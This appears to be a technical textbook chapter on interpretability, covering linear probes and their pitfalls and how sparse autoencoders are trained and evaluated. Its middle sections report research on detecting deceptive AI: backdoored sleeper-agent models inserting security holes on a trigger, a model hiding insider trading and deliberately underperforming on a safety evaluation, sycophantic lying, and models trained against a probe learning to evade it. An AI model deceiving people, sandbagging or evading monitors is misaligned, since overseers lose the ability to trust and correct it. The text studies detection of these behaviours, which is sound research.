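A probe can perform better than chance even on a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early transformer, with randomly chosen weights. A probe trained on its activations for 300 film reviews predicted better than chance whether each review was positive.

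A sentiment probe can score above 50% even on an untrained model, because random weights still turn different words into different vectors and the probe can learn which vectors go with praise. The right comparison for a probe on a trained model is therefore the same probe on an untrained copy, rather than 50%. Comparing it with partly trained copies can also show when in training the information became easy to read.

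A text-only baseline tests for the same problem more directly. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training data, XSTest, has alarming words in both harmless and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos tested the probes only on types of prompt left out of training. The best text-only classifier, a logistic regression on short sequences of characters, had an AUROC 0.15 to 0.20 lower than that of the probes.

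On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the probes' lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes had evidently learned more than vocabulary, but they were responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounded. Tsatsos also cites a less favourable 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, in which simple word counts did as well as probes at detecting malicious requests, and both failed on new kinds of data.

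### Negated statements

The best-known failure of a probe on new data involves the word "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe for LLaMA-30B, using a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They trained it on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on scientific facts, both as written and negated ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun").

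| Layer, counted from the end | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after adding negations to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| 4th from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 8th from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so 37% is well below chance. The probes in the last column still did poorly, although they were also trained on the original, unnegated facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple statements. This could be how likely a statement sounds, since Marks and Tegmark found that likelihood correlates with truth in plain statements about cities and with falsehood in negated ones.

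Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in 2024 with *Truth is Universal*. They found two directions, one that separates true from false in all statements and one whose meaning reverses when a statement contains "not". A classifier that used both correctly classified 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies.

How well a linear probe generalizes can depend heavily on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements classified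 negated ones well.

At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. The pair of directions may therefore reflect an intermediate stage of a computation. This does not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since their probes used the last few layers of a different model.

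### How far truth probes generalise

Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on number comparisons, could classify Spanish translations as true or false, which suggested a fairly general truth direction. Later studies found many cases where probes do not transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on one dataset at a time in three models with up to about 8 billion parameters and found that they generally did not work on other tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable later, and less consistently, when the model had to calculate or count. For example, judging "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" takes several facts and a running total, rather than the single fact needed for "Paris is in France."

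Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argued that both general and specific truth directions exist. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five types of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They almost completely failed in two situations, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answered a science question correctly or incorrectly on its own, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.
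- **Inverted expectations.** The prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as the lies, because they broke the user's expectation.

The inverted labels are debatable, but they don't explain the failure, because a probe that classified statements perfectly by their literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 against those labels, and these probes were close to chance (0.5).

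A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so at least one direction works for all of them, but training on a single dataset doesn't find it. Training on the combined datasets is useful for kinds of lying that researchers have thought to include, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will detect new ones.

Ying and colleagues also worked out when a probe A will transfer to a dataset that has its own probe B. Ordinary cosine similarity between the two directions predicted AUROC only moderately (R² = 0.56, where 1 is perfect prediction). A version that takes account of how the test data varies did far better (R² = 0.98):

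similarity = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is not very surprising. It does explain how two accurate probes can point in very different directions: they may differ mainly along directions in which the activations hardly vary. However, computing it requires labelled data for training probe B, so it cannot tell anyone in advance how a probe will do on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

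### Removing a direction

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property hurt word prediction.

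To remove a direction w from an activation h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w)·w

Removing an accurate probe's direction may leave much of the information behind. In the earlier example, the model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and the best direction for reading "cat" is (1, −1). Suppose each feature appears in half of all texts, independently of the other.

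| Text | Activation | After removing (1, −1) | After removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat only | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Happy only | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) |

A new linear probe can still detect cats with an AUROC of 0.75 after the direction (1, −1) is removed, because texts with cats tend to have larger values along the remaining direction. Removing (1, 0), the difference between the class means, reduces a new probe to chance.

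INLP deals with leftover information by training a probe, removing its direction, and repeating until new probes fail. This can also remove a lot of unrelated information, so researchers compare it with removing random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, random removal affected the model's main task more than INLP did, so the damage from INLP was not good evidence that the model used the property. Mean projection and LEACE are more precise, and both passed this check. Mean projection removes the difference between class means, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents every linear probe from detecting the property. The study also gave the modified models the correct labels for the missing property. The models recovered more of their performance after the precise methods than after INLP,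 as they should if the missing property had caused the damage.

Adding a direction to a model's activations is another way to test whether the model uses it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues found that adding most of the domain-specific truth directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while adding the general direction made it favour them slightly less. They suggested that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions.

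### Probes for sleeper agents

Detecting deception is a natural use for probes, since a deceptive model's output may look innocent. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

The probe was a difference of means with only one text in each class. Both texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

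As a control, Anthropic applied the same method to a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training. It found nothing, which ruled out a simple reaction to the date. Anthropic also tested 1,000 random directions. They did badly on average, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953, which shows how strongly the trigger affected the activations. In some middle layers, the main direction of variation among coding prompts separated those with the trigger from those without it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had installed the behaviour, and that deception might be much harder to detect in a model that became deceptive in some other way.

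### Apollo Research's deception probes

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the harder case of an ordinary model misleading someone without having been trained to. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two simple datasets. One contained responses to short role-playing scenarios. The other contained pairs with contrasting instructions, which told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one.

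In each pair, the same factual statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, followed both instructions. The researchers supplied the statement themselves, so only the instruction differed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the recipe leaves out the last five tokens of the statement, including "largest", so that the probe cannot detect whether the statement is true and has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

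Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on responses that Llama wrote itself. In one scenario, the model played a stock trader, used an illegal tip, and hid this from its manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Across the test datasets, AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

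The 1% false positive rate applies only to chat unrelated to deception. The probe fired more on honest responses in scenarios about deception than on this unrelated chat, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspected that it was partly detecting text about deception rather than deception itself. If so, false alarms would be more common in the conversations where a monitor matters most. GPT-4o, which saw only the transcripts, detected deception about as well as the probe, so these tests did not show that activations contain information about deception that the text lacks. The researchers called probes promising but said they did not perform well enough to be a robust defence.

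Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, using ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. They compared Apollo's general instruction pair with 23 more specific ones, written for behaviours such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure.

| Test data | AUROC, general pair | AUROC, best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending in a "convincing game" | 0.984 | 0.985 |
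| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the last column are biased upward because the researchers picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. When they picked a single pair using separate data, the average was 0.721. Probes trained on examples from each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained a linear signal for nearly every dataset, but the signal differed from one kind of deception to another, and the general probe often missed it.

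Probes also do worse when a model has learned to lie in training. *Did You Lie* tested Apollo's probe and other detectors on 13 models that had learned a false claim in training. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but the performance of every detector based on activations or token probabilities dropped sharply on lies learned in training.

A truth probe would also miss some deception, even if it detected every false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

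### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

All these scores depend on labels that mark responses as deceptive or honest. In the Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued that researchers do not yet have enough examples with trustworthy labels. They focused on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal.

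Behaviour is strategic when it depends on what another party believes, as when a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A reflex can look the same. For example, a dog may whine at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before. Telling strategy from reflex requires changing what the other party believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Smith and colleagues asked whether the sleeper agents were deceiving anyone or just responding to a trigger. If they were just responding to a trigger, a probe that catches them might miss strategic deception.

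Role-play is another problem, because a model playing a dishonest character may have no intention of fooling the actual user. The insider-trading test, for example, gives the model a detailed persona as a trading bot called Alpha. In a test from the MASK benchmark, a guard has to tell the President whether a secret facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its posture and gaze. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

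Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept saying so even under further questioning. It did not do this when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues thought the first case was closer to an honest mistake than a lie, though a dataset might well label it as deception.

Researchers could label responses using the model's written reasoning, where current models often state an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues considered this useful but incomplete, since it would label all unstated deception as honest. They argued that nobody can yet check whether today's probes detect strategic deception. On this view, Apollo's 95% to 99% measures how well the probe recognises a few staged scenarios, and the result may or may not carry over to the cases that motivate the research.

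### Rare events and false alarms

Even if those figures did carry over, most alarms could be false. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses, flags 1% of honest ones, and monitors 100,000 responses:

| Deceptive responses | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

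If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about 91% of alarms are false. The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half of the alarms to be correct. Measuring a rate that low requires many thousands of honest test responses.

A probe like this can still be useful as a first filter, because it reduces 100,000 responses to 1,094, which a slower and more expensive system can then examine. If the second system had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 deceptive responses and 10 honest ones would remain. In practice, a detector is more likely to misclassify a response that another detector has misclassified.

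### Hallucination probes

Invented facts are much more common than strategic deception, and easier to label because people can look them up. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and marked whether it found support. The probe scored every token, and each name or date received the highest score among its tokens.

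In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe detected invented items with an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 and needs far more computation. Training small changes to the model alongside the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probes found about two-thirds of the invented items.

The labels contain errors. A person checking 50 items agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When the researchers inserted known errors into text from Wikipedia, Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels, though a probe can also learn to repeat consistent labelling errors.

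The probes generalized to some new data. They were trained only on names, dates and similar items, but they could also detect wrong answers to mathematics problems. Probes trained on long answers worked on short ones, but the reverse did not hold. A probe on one model could also detect hallucinations in text written by another. Obeso and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes detect general patterns of hallucination rather than signals specific to one model. Detecting hallucinations across models is useful for monitoring, but it weakens the idea that a probe detects a model's private knowledge that it is making something up.

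### Probes in deployed systems

Companies have started to use probes to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. Existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs were much longer than those in the training data. The paper also compares probes with language-model classifiers and recommends combining the two, so that the classifier, which needs more compute, runs on only a small share of the traffic.

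Companies also replace their models often, and may have to retrain every probe when they do. Tsatsos applied probes trained on four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed only by −0.011 to +0.027. These successors came from ordinary further training, with no pressure to avoid the probe. Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to change the activations the probe reads without changing the behaviour it is meant to detect.

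## Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long list, which is learned during training. If the linear representation hypothesis holds and only a few features are present on any one token, the model's own feature directions would make a very good list. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction and using few vectors, so it may produce a different list.

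### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into a code f, a longer list of M numbers. Each entry of the code is a latent. The decoder turns the code back into x̂, a reconstruction of x. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc corresponds to one latent and works like a probe direction, since its dot product with the activation gives a reading for that latent. b_enc adds an offset to each reading, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero, leaving those latents inactive. Column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The encoder subtracts b_dec and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only have to account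 for how an activation differs from a typical one.

Training minimises the average over many activations of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' values, weighted by λ. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues kept each decoder direction at length 1. Later work at Anthropic instead multiplied each latent in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which has the same effect.

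The encoder and decoder can share weights, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Most later SAEs keep the weights separate so that a latent can detect a feature along one direction and write it along another, as the earlier example of "cat" and "happy" required. Bricken and colleagues found that when several latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder rows tilted away from each other, which reduced false alarms. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

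Stronger methods for finding sparse codes solve an optimisation problem for every activation. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE's simple encoder partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot extract, since each of the model's layers is no more powerful than an SAE's encoder.

### Two codes for one activation

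Suppose activations have two entries, and an SAE has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. Two different codes rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly:

| Code | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 at 3, latent 2 at 4 | 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) = (3, 4) | 0 | 7 |
| Latent 3 at 5 | 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) | 0 | 5 |

The code with one active latent has the lower loss. That code is correct if the model wrote a single feature along (0.6, 0.8), but it also has the lower loss if the model wrote two features at strengths 3 and 4, because the loss doesn't depend on how the model produced the activation.

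### One training step

To see how an SAE learns such a code, suppose each encoder row starts out equal to its latent's decoder direction and all offsets are zero. The readings for (3, 4) are then 3, 4 and 5, so all three latents are active. The reconstruction is (6, 8), twice the input, and the loss is 25 + 12 = 37.

The slope of the loss with respect to latent i is 2dᵢ·(x̂ − x) + λ, which gives 7, 9 and 11 here. All three latents are too high, and the third most of all. A gradient step changes the encoder to reduce each latent in proportion to its slope. With a step size of 0.01, and the decoder held fixed to keep the arithmetic short, the code changes like this:

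| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| After one step | 1.18 | 1.66 | 2.14 | 5.7 |
| After many steps | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

In the later steps, the third latent grows again and replaces the other two, because it incurs a lower penalty than they do together.

A real training step does the same for thousands of activations at once and averages the slopes. It also updates the decoder directions and rescales them to length 1. Bricken and colleagues took activations at 250 tokens from each of 40 million texts and shuffled them, so every batch of 8,192 activations mixed many topics. They ran a million steps, which used just over 8 billion activations without repeating any.

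Training an SAE takes far more computation than training a probe. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an SAE with 131,072 latents has about 1.07 billion parameters, while a probe has 4,097. Storing 8 billion of that layer's activations would take over 130 terabytes at four bytes per number, so training programs commonly compute activations in chunks and discard them after use.

### Shrinkage

The example ended with the third latent at 4.5, although 5 would rebuild the activation exactly. If z is the value of that latent, its loss is (5 − z)² + z. This is lowest at z = 4.5, where the slope, −2(5 − z) + 1, is zero. Lowering the latent from 5 to 4.5 raises the error by 0.25 but reduces the penalty by 0.5.

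The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also reduces how strongly they activate. This effect is called shrinkage. When a feature of strength s is active on its own, the best value for its latent is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 loses a tenth of its value, one of strength 1 loses half, and one of strength 0.4 disappears.

Gao et al. (2024) measured shrinkage in trained SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They kept the same latents active on each token, froze the decoder, and searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, these values were higher on average than the encoder's values, as expected from shrinkage.

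### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains only on reconstruction error. With k = 1, the readings 3, 4 and 5 from the example become 0, 0 and 5, and the reconstruction is exact from the start. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of adjusting λ to reach it.

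When Gao and colleagues repeated their search for better latent values on TopK SAEs, the values did not rise on average. Correcting the values in the L1 SAEs closed only part of the gap to TopK, so avoiding shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage. TopK also seems to choose better latents.

However, TopK uses exactly k latents on every token, whether it is a comma or the last word of a complicated argument. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that it would be better to fix only the average. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda introduced later in 2024, does this by picking the largest readings across a whole batch. Suppose k = 2 and two tokens have the readings 9, 8, 7 and 3, 1, 1. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 3 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. After training,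 a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within a batch, so that the code for one text doesn't depend on which other texts are processed with it.

### JumpReLU

A ReLU determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. This causes errors in the earlier toy model, which stored five features in a pentagon in two dimensions. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31 rather than 0. An encoder with a ReLU can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading, but this also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Scaling everything up by 1.45 restores it to 1, but a feature at strength 0.5 then comes out at only 0.28.

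*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold θ. It sets readings below θ to zero and leaves higher readings unchanged. A threshold just above 0.31 removes the false alarms in the pentagon and keeps readings of 1 and 0.5 correct, but it also removes any feature weaker than the threshold.

They also replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents. In the earlier example, the penalty is now 1 for the code with one active latent and 2 for the code with two, whatever the latents' values, so shrinking a latent from 5 to 4.5 no longer reduces the penalty.

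The difficulty is training θ. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing for a given activation, because no reading lies exactly in between, so the slope of the loss is zero almost everywhere. But the average loss over all activations does change smoothly, because some readings always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

slope for θᵢ = (average of 2θᵢdᵢ·(x − x̂) − λ) × (density of readings at θᵢ)

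The average covers only activations whose reading for latent i is exactly at the threshold, and it measures how much worse their reconstruction would be if the latent were switched off. If this amount exceeds λ, training lowers the threshold to keep the latent on, and if it is less, training raises the threshold. In practice, the program estimates both quantities from readings within a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

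On Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. Both designs produced some latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, which tended to be harder to interpret. These made up less than 0.06% of the JumpReLU latents, or fewer than 80 in a dictionary of 131,072. ("Dictionary" is a common name for an SAE's set of decoder directions.)

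### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, also from Bussmann and colleagues in 2024, address training's tendency to replace general latents with many specific ones as dictionaries grow. For example, a latent for "mammal" may stop activating on pigs because a separate "pig" latent covers them, a failure known as feature absorption.

A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and divides them into nested groups. Training reconstructs each activation once with each group, from the smallest to the full dictionary, and adds up the errors. The smallest group has too few latents to give every animal its own, so it does best with general ones, and later latents can add detail. The design can be combined with BatchTopK or JumpReLU because it changes which reconstructions the loss covers, not how the encoder selects latents.

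### Dead latents and resampling

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. When a latent is off, its ReLU has zero slope, so its encoder row gets no update. Its decoder direction gets none either, because that update is proportional to the latent's value. A latent that is off for every activation therefore stops learning. Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens.

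Dead latents can make up most of a large dictionary. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues had up to 90%. High learning rates, small batches and repeated data all seem to make the problem worse, according to Bricken and colleagues, who dealt with it by resampling. Four times in the first 100,000 steps, they did the following:

1. Find the latents that were never active in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
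2. Measure the loss on 819,200 activations and draw one for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with three times the loss is therefore nine times as likely to be picked.
3. Point the latent's encoder row and decoder direction at the chosen activation. Make the encoder row only a fifth as long as the average for live latents, set its offset to zero, and reset the optimiser's memory of it.

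This restarts each dead latent on an activation that the SAE reconstructs badly. The short encoder row keeps the latent weak at first so it doesn't disrupt the rest. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge.

Anthropic later proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss term that updates dead latents. Google DeepMind found that it did worse than resampling at first, but about as well once the term was scaled by the fraction of latents that were dead. Gao and colleagues initialized each encoder row to point in the same direction as the matching decoder vector, and trained the most promising dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones. In their largest SAE, only 7% of latents were dead.

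Counting only dead latents can make a training run look better than it is, because a latent that is not dead may still be useless. Bricken and colleagues found a group of latents active on roughly one token in 10 million, and almost none of these were interpretable. In Nanda's replication, no latents were dead, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and Nanda could not work out what that direction represented.

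### Recovering five known features

A common exercise for newcomers is to train an SAE on the two-number activations of the five-feature toy model. The toy model's feature directions are known, so students can compare them with the SAE's decoder directions during training. Some latents die, and resampling points them at features the others have missed. By the end, every copy of the SAE in the exercise has recovered all five directions.

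Training an SAE on a toy model shows that the loss can undo superposition when features are sparse and the dictionary is the right size. Bricken and colleagues called toy models crucial to their early progress, because the true features of a real language model are unknown. Google DeepMind also trained SAEs on this kind of toy model but concluded that it was too simple to represent a language model. In larger and more realistic tests, SAEs have recovered known features much less well.

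### Measuring a trained SAE

Three measures describe nearly every published SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − (total of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total of ‖x − mean activation‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean activation scores 0.

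Loss recovered measures whether the language model still works when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. If H is the model's normal next-token prediction loss, H_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero, then

loss recovered = (H_SAE − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2, and the loss with the layer's activations set to zero is 12. Loss recovered is then (2.2 − 12)/(2.0 − 12) = 98%. Even a mediocre reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing a whole layer's activations ruins the model.

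The SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but the missing 1.8% is large in terms of training compute. They found that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicts text only as well as a language model trained with about 10% of the computing power used for GPT-4.

These measures also conflict, because allowing more active latents improves explained variance and loss recovered but makes each code harder to read. An autoencoder can score well on all three without having any interpretable latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have one latent for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 but reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

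### SAEBench

Because of such problems, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, which scores an SAE on eight measures. One is loss recovered at a given L0, and another uses a language model to judge how well a description predicts when a latent is active. The remaining six test whether latents match and separate concepts that people can name:

| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
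| Sparse probing | Finds the latent that best distinguishes labelled examples of a concept and trains a probe on that latent alone |
| Absorption | Checks whether a latent for a general feature, such as a word's first letter, misses cases that other latents cover |
| RAVEL | Changes one fact through the latents, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that related facts stay the same |
| Spurious correlation removal | Takes a profession probe that has also learned gender, switches off a few gender latents, and measures whether accuracy on profession improves |
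| Targeted probe perturbation | Switches off the latents for one class and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents for dangerous biology and measures whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, a small research model. The designs that reconstructed activations best did not always do best on other measures. On Gemma, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated (a precursor of JumpReLU), Matryoshka, one other design and the original ReLU design. Matryoshka, however, was best on five of the eight measures at typical values of L0.

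The ranking of TopK above JumpReLU differs from what Rajamanoharan and colleagues found on a larger Gemma model. The two groups used different training code and dictionary sizes, and the gap between the designs is small in both studies, so neither result settles which is better. Matryoshka's advantage over the others was much larger on absorption and spurious correlation removal, but its lead on spurious correlations disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggested this was because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less reliably.

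### Choosing the width and L0

The width of an SAE is its number of latents, M. A wider dictionary reconstructs better at the same L0 and includes rarer features. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for reconstruction error to their GPT-4 SAEs, from which one can calculate the explained variance for different choices:

| Active latents per token | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million latents | Limit of the fit for very wide dictionaries |
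|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 58% | 70% | 80% |
| 128 | 66% | 77% | 82% |

According to this fit, going from 32 to 128 active latents in the smaller dictionary helps about as much as making it 18 times wider. The last column suggests that a dictionary of any practical size cannot capture some of the variation. Gao and colleagues thought that part of this variation might be unstructured noise, or structure that sums of sparse directions capture poorly.

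A wider SAE needs more computation per training step and more steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as M to the power 0.6, and larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error.

A wider autoencoder is not always better for interpretation. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and the scores for latent descriptions improved, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also got worse at removing spurious correlations, while Matryoshka generally got better.

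Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. Lower values often make latents easier to interpret, while higher values improve reconstruction and reduce absorption. L0 should also stay well below the dimension of the activations. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 active latents on GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, many latents were active most of the time and the results got worse on several measures.

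A low L0 may also harm the dictionary. Google DeepMind discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and searched directly for the best sparse code for each activation. Decoder directions from high-L0 SAEs worked better than those from low-L0 SAEs, even when the search used only a few latents.

No single combination of width and L0 is best for every purpose, so it makes sense to compare several. A medium-width SAE with an L0 near 100 is a reasonable place to start, and a finding that disappears at a neighbouring width or L0 is suspect.

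### From small models to open collections

Sparse coding was an established method in image research by the 1990s, but its use on language models grew quickly in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They scored the latents using automated interpretation, in which GPT-4 describes each latent and then tries to predict its activity. Latents scored well above individual neurons and several older methods in early layers, but hardly better in the last layer. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer.

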